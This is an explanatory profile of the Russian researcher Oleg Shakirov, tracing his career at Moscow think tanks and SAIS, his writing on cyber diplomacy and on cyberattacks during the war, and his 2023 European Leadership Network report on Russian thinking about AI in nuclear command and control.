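# Oleg Shakirov: career and work on AI and international security

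## Who is Oleg Shakirov, and where has he worked?

Oleg Shakirov is a Russian researcher who works on international cyber policy and arms control. He spent much of his career at policy institutes in Moscow and later became a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. Readers interested in AI are most likely to come across his 2023 report on how Russian authors think about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces. He wrote it for the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank on European security.

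Most public information about his career comes from short biographies by the institutions that hosted or published him. Several are undated, and at least one is still online but out of date, so the timing of some of his jobs is approximate.

### The terms his work relies on

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement, or making them visible to the other side so that neither has to assume the worst. Conventional arms control covers non-nuclear forces. The standard example is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each side could keep on the continent, and let inspectors check compliance. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

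Cyber diplomacy is negotiation between states over rules and cooperation for dealing with attacks on computer systems. In a set of conference slides, *Дипломатия и защита критической инфраструктуры от киберугроз* ("Diplomacy and the protection of critical infrastructure from cyber threats"), Shakirov (2021) traced Russian-American cyber diplomacy to closed consultations between the two countries' military experts in 1996 and a statement on common security challenges in 1998. He also cited the Geneva summit of June 2021, where President Biden gave the Russian side a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water supply, that he wanted off limits to attack by any means.

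Arms control methods work poorly for cyberattacks. Inspectors can't count malicious code the way they count tanks, and the attackers include volunteers whom no government fully controls. After hackers disrupted the airline Aeroflot in July 2025, Shakirov wrote in *Escalation in Cyberspace* that there were no ready-made templates for agreements to ban or limit such attacks.

Nuclear command and control (nuclear C2) means the people, procedures and systems a state uses to direct its nuclear forces and order their use. It depends on early warning, which is the satellites, radars and staff that detect a missile attack and judge whether it is real. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who waits for certainty may lose the means to respond.

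Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first. It usually depends on each side's confidence that enough of its forces would survive an attack to hit back. A government that loses this confidence, say because it believes a rival can find its hidden missiles or blind its radars, has a reason to fire early. Much of the debate about AI in nuclear forces is over whether the technology would strengthen or erode that confidence.

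Shakirov addressed the recommendations of his ELN report to the P5, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel also have nuclear weapons but are not part of the P5.

### Education and the Moscow institutes

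Shakirov received a specialist degree, a Russian qualification that usually takes five years, from the international faculty of South Ural State University in Chelyabinsk in 2010. He received a master's degree from SAIS in 2015. Both dates appear in PIR Center's biography *Shakirov, Oleg I*, dated August 2021, and in the speaker's note that the Fletcher Eurasia Club (2022) published for a talk he gave at Tufts University. Neither biography covers the years between the degrees.

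According to PIR Center, Shakirov was an expert on foreign policy and security at the Center for Strategic Research from 2016 to 2019. This Moscow think tank is formally a non-profit but has worked very closely with the government. It was founded in 1999, when its staff drafted an economic programme for Vladimir Putin's first presidential term. While Shakirov was there, former finance minister Alexei Kudrin led its work on a reform strategy for the presidential term that began in 2018.

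Shakirov was also involved with PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nuclear nonproliferation and global security founded in 1994, both during that job and after it. From 2017 he was its contact person for the OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions. The network is an association of research institutes linked to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In 2018 he worked on the network's project about the future of conventional arms control. He also became a PIR Center consultant in a programme on global and regional security.

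PIR Center is non-governmental but has close ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. It runs a master's programme in international security with MGIMO, the ministry's university, and one of the center's editors was studying there, according to PIR Center's *Shakhov, Yuriy A*. Officials and academics from the ministry's institutions also take part in its discussions. When Shakirov gave the main talk at a seminar on cyberwarfare in March 2023, Vadim Kozyulin, who headed a research centre at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, was among those who spoke from the floor (PIR Center, 2023).

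Shakirov once worked at the Diplomatic Academy, which trains Russian diplomats. It is the only employer in his record that is plainly part of the state. His dates there are also the hardest to establish. The Fletcher Eurasia Club and the European Leadership Network's undated author biography, *Oleg Shakirov*, both mention the job, but neither gives a year or a job title.

Biographies from around 2021 differ on where Shakirov worked. In August 2021, PIR Center described him primarily as an analyst at SearchInform, a Russian company that sells software for preventing data leaks. None of the other biographies mentions this job. Defense One's *Oleg Shakirov*, an author note at an American defence news site, lists him as senior expert at the Center for Advanced Governance, along with his PIR Center consultancy and a podcast. The note is undated, but it accompanies an article about a ransomware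 summit that the Biden administration had recently held without Russia. The first such summit met in October 2021, so the note probably dates from that autumn. Crisis Group's *Russian Digital Diplomacy*, a podcast episode, introduced him with the same two posts.

So he may have held both jobs at once, or moved from one to the other within a few months, or one of the notes was already out of date when it appeared. By November 2022, the Fletcher Eurasia Club listed the Center for Advanced Governance among his former employers. The center was another Moscow think tank, and it focused on public administration. His biographies give no information about its funding or its relationship to the government.

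He also had looser ties to two organizations. In 2021 and 2023, PIR Center named him as an expert of the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank that the Foreign Ministry helped to found. At the same time, he belonged to the Younger Generation Leaders Network on Euro-Atlantic Security, which brings together younger professionals from Russia, Ukraine, other European countries and North America.

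### Tufts and Johns Hopkins

In March 2022, soon after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Shakirov said publicly that it was a war and a tragic mistake. The Russian government called it a "special military operation".

That autumn he was a visiting scholar at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He also continued to work with PIR Center. The Fletcher Eurasia Club listed him as both a visiting scholar and a PIR Center consultant for its seminar on 29 November 2022, and PIR Center still called him a consultant at its own event in March 2023.

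It is less clear when he started his doctorate. ELN and *Oleg Shakirov*, a profile by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, both call him a PhD student at SAIS, but neither text is dated. The earliest firm date for him there is 9 October 2024, when he returned to Fletcher to speak about cyberattacks on Russia. The event notice, the Hitachi Center for Technology and International Affairs' *RUnet Under Attack* (2024), introduced him as coming from Johns Hopkins SAIS. Judging by his titles at the time, he appears to have returned to SAIS, where he had taken his master's degree, between the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2024.

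Taken alone, a later byline would mean that Shakirov had a second stay at Tufts. Two articles from the summer of 2025 on the Fletcher School's website carry the line "Visiting Scholar at the Fletcher School" under his name. One is about Aeroflot, whose flights were disrupted by a cyberattack on 28 July. The other, *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, is about an attack on the makers of modified drone software. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, dated that attack to earlier in July.

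That is probably wrong. Both articles are reprints, one from *Forbes* and one from his newsletter, and the introduction to the Aeroflot piece calls him a graduate student at Johns Hopkins, directly below a byline identifying him as a Fletcher scholar. ELN mentions only the stay in autumn 2022, and Fletcher's own notice of October 2024 did not use the title. The simplest explanation is that the website's editors reused an old label. A second, parallel appointment is possible, but no dated source supports one.

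PIR Center's biography is also out of date. It still lists him as a consultant based in Moscow, but it is marked "08/21" at the end. ELN lists PIR Center among the places where he worked "previously". The last dated evidence of the consultancy is from March 2023, so it ended sometime after that, but neither he nor PIR Center has published the date.

There is even less evidence for 2026. On his personal website, Shakirov keeps a table called *Кто работает по ру* (roughly, "Who hacks Russia"), which lists published reports about hacking groups that attack Russian organisations. He last updated it on 3 November 2026, adding 68 reports, so he was clearly still doing research then. He signs the table as the writer of the Telegram channel "Cyberwar" and gives no institution. No source from 2026 establishes whether he is still a student at SAIS, has finished, or has taken up another post.

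### In what sense is he independent?

The Record has twice described Shakirov as "independent". In October 2022, *West conducting cyber ‘sabotage’ on Russia, deputy foreign minister claims* called him "an independent Russian researcher" and, in the same sentence, a visiting scholar at Tufts. In July 2025, *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* called him an "independent Russian cybersecurity expert". The word probably means that he was not speaking for a government, rather than that he had no affiliation, since he had at least two in 2022.

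Shakirov's comments in the 2022 article differed from both the Russian foreign ministry's account and that of pro-Ukrainian hackers. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Oleg Syromolotov, had accused the United States and the European Union of a campaign of sabotage. Shakirov pointed to pro-Ukrainian groups as a constant source of attacks, but said it was hard to get a full picture because some victims stay silent and the hackers exaggerate. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer collective, said it had attacked LOESK, a power supplier in the St Petersburg region, on 12 October in response to Russian strikes on 10 October. Shakirov noticed that LOESK's website had shown a message about the attack on 8 October, two days before the strikes.

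At other times he has put Russia's official complaints to American audiences. At a Fletcher panel in October 2021, he argued that Russia publicises attacks on its own systems less than the United States does, and said that "more than half of the attacks come from the U.S.", according to Avaneszadeh's *The Fletcher School Convenes a Panel of Cyber Experts*. The write-up gives no source for the figure. The organisers had invited him partly to explain Moscow's position, so this one remark is weak evidence of loyalty to the Russian government.

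His employers do not settle the question either. They range from a ministry's academy to a software company, and most of the think tanks in between depended to some degree on access to officials. Working at such places gives a researcher a good view of how Russian policymakers talk, but also reasons to be careful about what he writes. His March 2022 statement is the clearest case on record in which he departed from the official line.

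Shakirov's stated interests changed as he moved. In 2021, PIR Center listed European security and conventional arms control first, followed by the effect of digital technologies on international security. The list in the Institute for Security and Technology's later profile began with negotiations on cyber norms and also included the cyber side of the war in Ukraine. On the social network Bluesky, Shakirov (2025) described his subjects as "Russian foreign policy, cyber security, arms control". None of these lists includes artificial intelligence.

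## How did he come to AI from arms control and cyber policy?

Shakirov has not publicly explained why he took up AI, so any account of how he came to it is inferred from what he published and when. His first known post about AI is from October 2019, five weeks after his main paper on conventional arms control and two years before his article on ransomware, so the dates don't show a neat progression from one subject to the next. AI seems to have been a side interest for most of that time.

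### Troop movements in the Baltic

The OSCE Network's 2018 project, in which Shakirov took part for PIR Center, ended that December with a report on the areas where NATO and Russian forces face each other. In *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe*, Zellner, Remler and colleagues proposed a Baltic "contact zone" made up of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, eastern Germany, Belarus and part of western Russia. Governments would limit deployments and exercises inside the zone and notify each other about rapid-deployment forces and long-range weapons outside it.

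Shakirov's contribution is hard to judge. He is one of 17 listed authors but was not among those who led the work, a coordinator and a drafting group of three. The group deliberately left out cyber threats, which it thought belonged in a different framework, and autonomous weapons, which it treated as a problem for later. Shakirov later wrote about both cyberattacks and military AI.

He wrote his next paper on the region with just one co-author, Evgeny Buzhinskiy, and the European Leadership Network published it on 3 September 2019. Buzhinskiy, a retired lieutenant-general, chaired PIR Center's executive board and had once run the Russian Defence Ministry's international treaties department. They thanked Vladislav Chernov, a former head of Russia's delegation to arms control talks in Vienna, for an "important contribution". Both older men had also been in the OSCE Network group.

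In *Outlines for future conventional arms control in Europe*, Buzhinskiy and Shakirov (2019) describe the danger as the speed with which modern forces can move and mass. Little regulates what navies do in the Baltic Sea. Each side therefore worries that the other will build up first. Buzhinskiy and Shakirov quote Russia's chief of the General Staff on NATO airfields and stockpiles that would let the alliance rush in reinforcements. They also cite a Latvian defence document on a surprise Russian attack that would cut the Baltic states off from the rest of NATO.

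So they proposed to restrict movement rather than count weapons. Both sides would accept the existing imbalance of forces. Russia would reduce military activity in its Western Military District, put its troops in Pskov and Kaliningrad in a more defensive posture and promise not to strengthen them. NATO would do the same in its part of the region. Neither side could move forces towards the line of contact except for defensive exercises or planned rotations. Governments would have to declare the purpose, destination, dates and numbers of each movement in advance. Movements would have to stay within agreed limits on size, duration and frequency, and inspectors would check them. If tensions fell, the two sides could go on to mothball runways, warehouses and naval berths, which would make it harder to bring in large formations.

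The Baltic coastal states would notify each other of certain naval activities, as Black Sea states had already agreed to do. The Baltic version would also cover joint exercises with outside countries, so a NATO member would have to give notice of exercises with the United States, and Russia of exercises with China.

These terms would probably have suited Russia better than NATO. Russia keeps ground forces close to the Baltic states, while NATO would have to bring most of its reinforcements from much further away. A limit on movement towards the border therefore hinders NATO's defence more than Russia's. Zellner and colleagues had warned that simple zones do not work when the sides have such different strategic depth, which is one reason they also wanted notification of forces outside the zone.

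Some doubted at the time that any such agreement was possible. A Russian International Affairs Council article acknowledged that the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was politically dead and that efforts to modernise the OSCE's main agreement on military transparency had stalled. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2020) considered the prospects poor because of Russian treaty violations, though it wanted NATO's north-eastern members to make balanced proposals of their own. Buzhinskiy and Shakirov had assumed there were no "aggressive intentions on either side" in the region, a premise that few governments there could have accepted after February 2022.

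### Should Washington have invited Russia?

In 2021 Shakirov wrote and spoke mostly about US-Russian talks on cyberattacks. The Geneva summit that June had opened two sets of consultations, one on strategic stability and one on information security. Shakirov compared them in an article that the Russian International Affairs Council published in English and Russian. He wrote that the two governments had decades of experience with nuclear talks but had yet to find workable solutions for cyberspace. Still, he thought the rivalry was political and that solutions could be political too.

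The article also shows how he reads official Russian statements. Andrei Krutskikh, then Russia's chief cyber diplomat, had said in 2018 that deterrence did not apply in cyberspace. A year later he warned that anyone who came to Russia with a cyber sword would die by it. Shakirov compared the two remarks and called Russia's attitude equivocal.

That October the United States gathered 30 countries to plan how to fight ransomware, malicious software that typically locks victims' files until they pay. It did not invite Russia, where many ransomware gangs operated. National security adviser Jake Sullivan called the participants "like-minded" governments, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2021).

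Shakirov thought this was a mistake. He made the case in *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia to Join the Counter-Ransomware Initiative*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published and Defense One also ran. He started from the premise that Russia had its own reasons to talk. Attackers had recently flooded Russian banks and the technology company Yandex with traffic, and Moscow wanted to negotiate with Washington about military uses of cyberspace as well. Then he gave three arguments for an invitation:

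- Russia would have more incentive to help if it shared ownership of the effort than if a US-led coalition treated it as part of the problem. Biden had said publicly that he did not hold the Russian government responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and Shakirov thought this had helped put cybersecurity at the top of the Geneva agenda.
- Russian police could contribute to investigations. In 2004 they helped Britain catch a gang that had extorted betting websites, and in 2010 the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested several people over a $9 million breach at the Royal Bank of Scotland, at the FBI's request. In 2016 Russia arrested suspects after a Dutch tip. It also had experience of tracing laundered money.
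- Working together on ransomware would build trust for wider talks at the United Nations, where a committee that included both countries was drafting a cybercrime convention.

He admitted that Russia and the West had rarely worked together on such cases, with three examples in 12 years. He also quoted an FBI official who saw no sign that Russia had gone after ransomware gangs.

A better test came three months later, in January 2022, when the FSB announced that it had arrested members of REvil and seized money from more than two dozen homes at the request of US authorities (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Restraining Russian Ransomware*, 2022). REvil, a group based in Russia, had attacked the meat processor JBS and the software supplier Kaseya in 2021.

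The arrests support his claim that Russian police could get results when their government wanted them to, but they count against his argument about incentives. Bilateral channels were enough for Russia to act, even though Washington had left it out of the October meeting. According to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), the two countries had already revived cooperation under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance by September 2021, and had reopened the line between their computer emergency teams.

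Then Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States suspended the consultations. Since the bilateral channels did not survive, Russian membership of the ransomware initiative probably would not have either. At the UN, the two countries had jointly sponsored a resolution on state behaviour in cyberspace in October 2021, but after the invasion they went back to proposing competing texts. The committee still finished the cybercrime convention. In October 2025 Shakirov noted on Bluesky that 63 states and the European Union had signed it, including Russia but not the United States.

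He mentioned the main objection to his argument but did not really answer it. American officials called Russia a safe haven for cybercriminals. If the Kremlin tolerated the gangs because they hurt its rivals, an invitation would have let it see how investigators worked without giving it much reason to stop the gangs. RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore, also wanted Washington to reach out to Russia, but said the problem would persist as long as Russia sheltered the criminals.

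### The cyber side of the war

After the invasion, Shakirov wrote less about negotiations and more about cyberattacks. He also discussed the attacks in his Fletcher talks and at the March 2023 seminar in Moscow. According to PIR Center, he complained at the seminar that "mythologized ideas about what cyber warfare is often prevail" because people had paid the subject little attention.

In his July 2025 article on the drone hack, he tries to replace such ideas with estimates. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front had written modified software for DJI drones, Chinese-made consumer models that both armies use. The software removes limits on height, distance and no-fly zones, and hides the drone from some detection tools. To keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians, the group installs it only at designated service centres, on laptops it supplies. The attackers got into the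 servers those laptops connected to, put a false message on the laptop screens and shut the servers down. The group then told hundreds of centres to stop work.

Shakirov used the group's own totals to estimate how many drones each day's pause would hold up. The group claimed 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 by early March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, which works out at about 500 to 560 a day. He acknowledged that the drone analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier figure as unverifiable, and that other modified software existed. He guessed that Ukrainian intelligence was responsible, because it had claimed a similar attack in 2024, but he labelled that part of the article speculative.

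The estimate is reasonable as an upper limit, because a pause only delays drones and the centres could work through the backlog later. The Record later reported that the attack had disabled the systems only "briefly", so the effect at the front was probably small. Shakirov argued more broadly that military innovations create new dependencies, which attackers may understand better than defenders do. That conclusion does not depend on the estimate.

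He applies the same caution to accusations between governments. In an October 2025 thread, he examined China's claim that the United States had attacked its National Time Service Center. He pointed out that the Chinese statement included no samples of the malicious software and only redacted internet addresses. At the time, his table of groups that hack Russia covered about 190 reports on 55 groups. Most had no reliable link to a state, and those that did were most often linked to China and Ukraine.

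### Where he publishes, and with whom

Shakirov writes for specialists in both English and Russian. The Russian International Affairs Council also published the Baltic brief. He publishes in Russian on his Telegram channel and in English in an infrequent newsletter, *Packets from Cyberia*. Besides the drone article, the newsletter has covered the nationalisation of cyber threat research and a fake case of cyber terrorism in the Altai region of Siberia.

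He also co-hosted *Peace Enforcement*, which Defense One called the first Russian podcast on international security.

Buzhinskiy is his only named co-author on a two-person paper. The OSCE Network group also included Łukasz Kulesa, then ELN's research director. That may be how the Baltic brief came to ELN, though neither he nor Shakirov has said so. After the Geneva summit Shakirov joined a panel on "cyber détente" with Chris Painter, a former cyber coordinator at the US State Department, and the former Indian ambassador Asoke Mukerji, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit*.

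According to the author note in the Baltic brief, Shakirov spent part of the time between his two degrees, in 2011–2012, as a news editor in the international broadcasting section of RIA Novosti. RIA Novosti was a state news agency, so the Diplomatic Academy was not his only state employer.

### The 2019 AI strategy

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first National AI Strategy on 10 October 2019. Shakirov posted a thread summarising it the next day.

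The strategy is mostly about the economy, health care and education. It defines AI as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions and do at least about as well as people on specific tasks. One goal it sets for basic research is artificial general intelligence, a system that can solve varied problems as a person can. By 2024 Russia was to have new data centres and microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones. By 2030 its AI software companies were to be among the world leaders and its shortage of specialists was to end. One of the strategy's principles is technological sovereignty, which means relying mainly on Russian technology.

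Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019), which translated the text, found no concrete deadlines, budget or enforcement mechanisms in it. Putin's decree did tell the government to provide money each year, but it did not specify amounts.

The strategy lists national security among its goals but has no section on weapons. Two passages in CSET's translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), are still relevant to nuclear forces. One acknowledges that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, so users may doubt or reject their results. An officer with minutes to judge a missile warning would have the same problem. The other passage calls for laws that let AI systems make some decisions for public authorities, except in functions that protect the public and the nation. Nothing shows that Shakirov was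 thinking about nuclear weapons when he summarised the strategy.

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy was still in its original form when Shakirov wrote his ELN report on AI in nuclear forces. TASS reported that Putin later signed about 40 pages of amendments to it, in February 2024, partly in response to Western sanctions.

The most likely link between the thread and the report is that ELN wanted someone who could read Russian military and policy writing and turn it into proposals for governments, though this is only an inference. He had done both for the Baltic brief ELN published four years earlier. His cyber work may also have brought him closer to the subject. According to PIR Center, Russian officials in the 2021–22 talks were especially interested in preventing cyberattacks on military command and control systems.

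## What does his 2023 report say about AI in Russia's nuclear forces?

The European Leadership Network (ELN) commissioned four papers on how experts in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom think about AI in nuclear decision-making. Shakirov wrote the Russian one, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, which ELN published on 13 November 2023. The 38-page paper is an annotated bibliography with eight recommendations to the P5.

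The Russian military authors he surveys are most specific about using AI for support jobs, such as supply and maintenance. They also see a use for it in early warning, mainly to process radar data. They have published little about command, but generally agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The project behind the report

The papers were part of an ELN project on AI and strategic stability, which the US State Department's arms control bureau funded. Héloïse Fayet wrote the paper on France, Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan the one on China, and Alice Saltini, ELN's research coordinator, the one on Britain. ELN did not commission one on the United States because most of the existing literature was about that country.

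The four sets of authors presented their findings at a workshop. ELN then held a second workshop, where experts from all five states played out crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command systems. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) combined the papers and the workshops into a single report. ELN presented the results with the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, on the day Shakirov's paper came out.

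In the second year of the war in Ukraine, the US government paid for Shakirov's survey of the nuclear debate in his own country, Russia. That could make a Russian reader suspicious, but he worked from published Russian texts, which other researchers can check.

### What he read

Shakirov relied mainly on Russian military journals for support tasks, early warning and command, and used international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He sometimes added remarks by officials and practitioners.

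He observed that these two groups of authors only occasionally overlap. Military authors write about technical and operational problems, while international relations scholars treat the same problems as matters of diplomacy and politics. An engineer who proposes better radar software may therefore not consider how Washington would react, and the scholars who do may not know what the software does.

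*French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) could draw on official strategies and doctrines. Shakirov had fewer such documents to use. Saltini's table of the uses each state sees for AI in nuclear systems cites official sources for the other four countries, but only the "expert community" for Russia. The Russian Defence Ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022, which Shakirov mentions, but has not published the text.

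His survey is therefore evidence of what Russians were willing to discuss in print by 2023. It can't establish which systems the armed forces had deployed, and authors with access to secret programmes may have left out the most important ones. It also predates the armaments programme for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalised in December 2025 and which includes plans to use AI in the strategic nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

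### What Russian officers mean by AI

Shakirov quotes Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich used the definition of military AI from the encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, the service that operates Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. The encyclopaedia defines military AI as research into models, systems and devices that imitate human intellectual activity, such as perception and logical inference.

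The encyclopaedia lists three applications: decision support, "intelligent" weapons (mainly missile guidance) and expert systems. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge so that software can apply it to new cases, and it can show how it reached an answer. Engineers were building such systems decades before today's neural networks, so a Russian author who writes that the nuclear forces already use AI may mean this older technology.

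The most prominent military author in the survey is Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Burenok called AI "one of the main venues for scientific and technological progress", in the translation Shakirov gives. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, wrote that serious analysis of military AI was scarce in Russia and considered Burenok's work an exception. Shakirov describes Burenok as head of the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, but Fink had written two years earlier that he was a former head who kept close ties to it.

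### Supply, maintenance and guards

The most detailed proposals are for auxiliary functions, the tasks that support nuclear forces without commanding them.

Stefanovich describes a 2015 paper by Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov, who modelled an automated supply system for units that carry intercontinental missiles on large trucks. These units need supplies on the move, possibly while an enemy is jamming their communications. The researchers estimated that their system would improve control, make communications more stable under jamming and greatly reduce the amount of information sent. Less radio traffic might also make the launchers harder to find.

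The other proposal, from 2018, would predict when missile equipment will wear out. Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky took measurements that indicate a machine's condition, calculated a weight for each, and used a neural network to estimate how much longer the components would work. Shakirov quotes an account of this model by Stefanovich, who expected such tools to be very useful because Russia has repeatedly extended the service life of old missiles.

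The evidence for the model was thin, though, because its developers had tested it on air conditioners. Success there doesn't establish that the method would work for missiles. Air conditioners run for long periods, so engineers can collect plenty of data on wear, while a missile spends years in storage or on alert and flies once.

Citing Shakirov, Saltini writes that Russia now also uses AI to guard sites through video surveillance, protect fixed and mobile objects, and safeguard patrol routes. Other support tasks in the Russian literature include information security and improving communication channels.

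### Early warning

Stefanovich writes that the main uses of AI in early warning would be assessing a threat and predicting the damage. Software would help staff determine an attack's size, origin and possible intent, and then prepare a response.

Russian authors also want AI to improve the radars themselves. Older algorithms are poor at some newer tasks, such as recognising the type of object detected. A Russian radar designer told TASS in February 2021 that the early-warning stations would get elements of AI but would not start "thinking".

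Shakirov also quotes an account of how the system handled an actual missile launch. The radars and command posts detected the launch, but the staff analysed the missile's flight parameters and decided whether the detection was valid.

According to Saltini, Russian authors consider radar processing a fairly safe use of AI because a malfunction there would do comparatively little harm. Some Russian experts are more cautious, and their argument seems stronger. Staff can only analyse the data they receive, so if the software misidentifies an object, they may be checking its conclusion against data that contains the same mistake. A second sensor that doesn't use the same software would be a better check. Participants in ELN's crisis exercises asked for something similar, and many chose traditional early-warning systems over AI.

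### Automated or automatic?

Russian technical writing distinguishes between an automated system (*avtomatizirovannaya*) and an automatic one (*avtomaticheskaya*). In an automated system, machines do part of the work, but a person has to act before the process can finish. An automatic system runs without human involvement. For example, an automated command network might carry a launch order to missile crews within seconds, but someone would still have to give the order. An automatic network could send the order as soon as its sensors registered an attack.

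English speakers often use the two words interchangeably, so they can easily misread a Russian statement that nuclear command is "automated" as meaning that a computer can start a war.

The hardest case is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. According to Saltini, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for use if an attack hit Moscow or cut communications, but rejected it and built a semi-automated one. This system could pass launch authority to officers on the ground if sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack, such as light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure.

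Stefanovich writes that a human always remains part of Perimeter's decision chain. On his account this is a political choice, and he considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thinks the idea of giving machines the authority to launch one in advance could return if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

Most of the command uses that Russian authors discuss are less drastic. Stefanovich lists moving forces out of the way of an attack, planning retaliation and merging data from different sources in real time. Other authors in Shakirov's survey are concerned with the volume of data that commanders handle, much of it contradictory. They want automated systems to help commanders make better decisions as war speeds up. According to Saltini, some analysts would go further and build AI into the whole command structure.

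Saltini found general agreement among Russian authors that people should always have the central role in the use of nuclear weapons. Bendett (2023) writes in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" also guides the Defence Ministry's AI research. Saltini still rated Russia as less transparent than China about how this works in practice.

The consensus that a person must give the final order does little to address two problems. Stefanovich worries about officers who remain formally in charge but base their judgement entirely on a machine's output. An enemy who tampered with the data could then influence the decision without touching the launch system.

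### Strategic stability

Shakirov writes that scholars of international relations mostly see AI as destabilising. One concern is that AI-equipped drones could attack nuclear forces or command posts. If such drones could find and destroy mobile launchers, Russia would be less sure of being able to retaliate.

Stefanovich is more positive about Russia's own weapons. He argues that AI can help them survive an attack, hit their targets and get past missile defences. That should strengthen stability as the Russian Foreign Ministry understands it, because the ministry bases stability on an assured ability to retaliate.

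The two views are compatible, because a more accurate Russian missile that can evade defences may reassure Moscow and alarm Washington. Stefanovich accepts that new weapons add to this rivalry, and he wants regular talks about nuclear modernisation. He also warns that underwater drones such as Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon would be very dangerous if they went out of control or ran into an adversary's drones. He would deal with such encounters through additions to international conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents.

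### The eight recommendations

Shakirov recommends that the P5 define, discuss and study the problem, but none of his recommendations would stop a state from putting AI into its nuclear forces. Saltini goes much further in her synthesis, calling for a moratorium on putting high-risk models into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. Her British paper, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, suggests a joint P5 pledge to keep people involved in critical nuclear decisions. Governments that barely trust each other would find Shakirov's steps easier to accept, but those steps would also constrain them less.

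Shakirov thinks a lack of common language hampers discussion both between and within countries. He suggests adding a section on AI, or more broadly on the security of command and control, to the P5's existing glossary of key nuclear terms.

The Russian debate offers good test cases for a glossary, which would need separate entries for "automated" and "automatic". It would also need to define "AI", since the Russian encyclopaedia's definition includes expert systems, while Saltini's moratorium is aimed at large neural networks. All five states support keeping "humans in the loop", but she found it unclear how far they mean the same thing. A glossary would help each state understand what the others had promised, though it would not make them keep those promises.

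Many debates about nuclear AI focus on worst cases, such as a nuclear war started by an error in an AI system or an attack on one. Shakirov proposes "fear-mapping", in which states list all their fears, analyze each one and look for ways to avoid the danger.

One fear is that faulty warning software could cause a launch. This would require the software to report an attack that isn't real, other sensors to fail to reveal the mistake, staff to accept the report and a leader to act on it. States could discuss safeguards for each step. In doing so, two governments might also find that they fear different things.

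A frank list would be awkward to share, because rivals could learn from it where a state thinks its own systems are weak. Governments would probably be more forthcoming about other countries' systems. Saltini took up the idea, crediting Shakirov, and suggested that the UN's disarmament office or its disarmament research institute could design and collate the reports.

Starting with their 1972 arms control agreements, Moscow and Washington promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that each used to check the other's compliance. Experts have since discussed extending the promise to cover cyberattacks explicitly, protect non-military space assets and include more countries. Shakirov asks whether it could also apply to AI in nuclear forces, and which targets should be off limits to cyberattacks.

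Russia has an interest in this because, as Saltini notes, its nuclear doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command systems as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. She reports that China opposes nuclear states using AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. Shakirov's proposal covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them, so an agreement could include both his proposal and China's position.

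It would be hard to write, though, because a state would have to identify the systems it wanted protected, and might not want to. It would also struggle to tell spying from preparation for an attack, since an intruder who only wants to read data may use the same access as one who plans to corrupt it. Shakirov presents the idea as a question of feasibility, which seems about right.

AI could change nuclear forces even if it is never used in the command system. Shakirov wants states to examine how using AI in support tasks might affect functions critical to command, and how to reduce the risk.

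Faulty maintenance software, for instance, could lead commanders to count on missiles that won't work. A hacked supply system could reveal the positions of mobile launchers. Although neither system gives orders, both could affect whether a country can retaliate, or believes it can.

This is perhaps his most useful recommendation, because Saltini found that experts in all five countries had scarcely debated the problem. Her risk framework grades AI by where a state uses it. Monitoring the condition of equipment counts as low impact, logistics as moderate, and suggesting actions in a crisis as high. This ranking can understate the risk from a low-impact system that a high-impact one depends on.

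The other four recommendations are shorter:

- States should learn from fields where AI risk assessment and safety audits are more mature, especially about how to establish confidence in a system and make it transparent and interpretable.
- They should look for uses of AI that could make relations between them more stable.
- They should analyse how far conventional weapons with AI, such as drones, threaten nuclear forces and command systems, and what to do about it.
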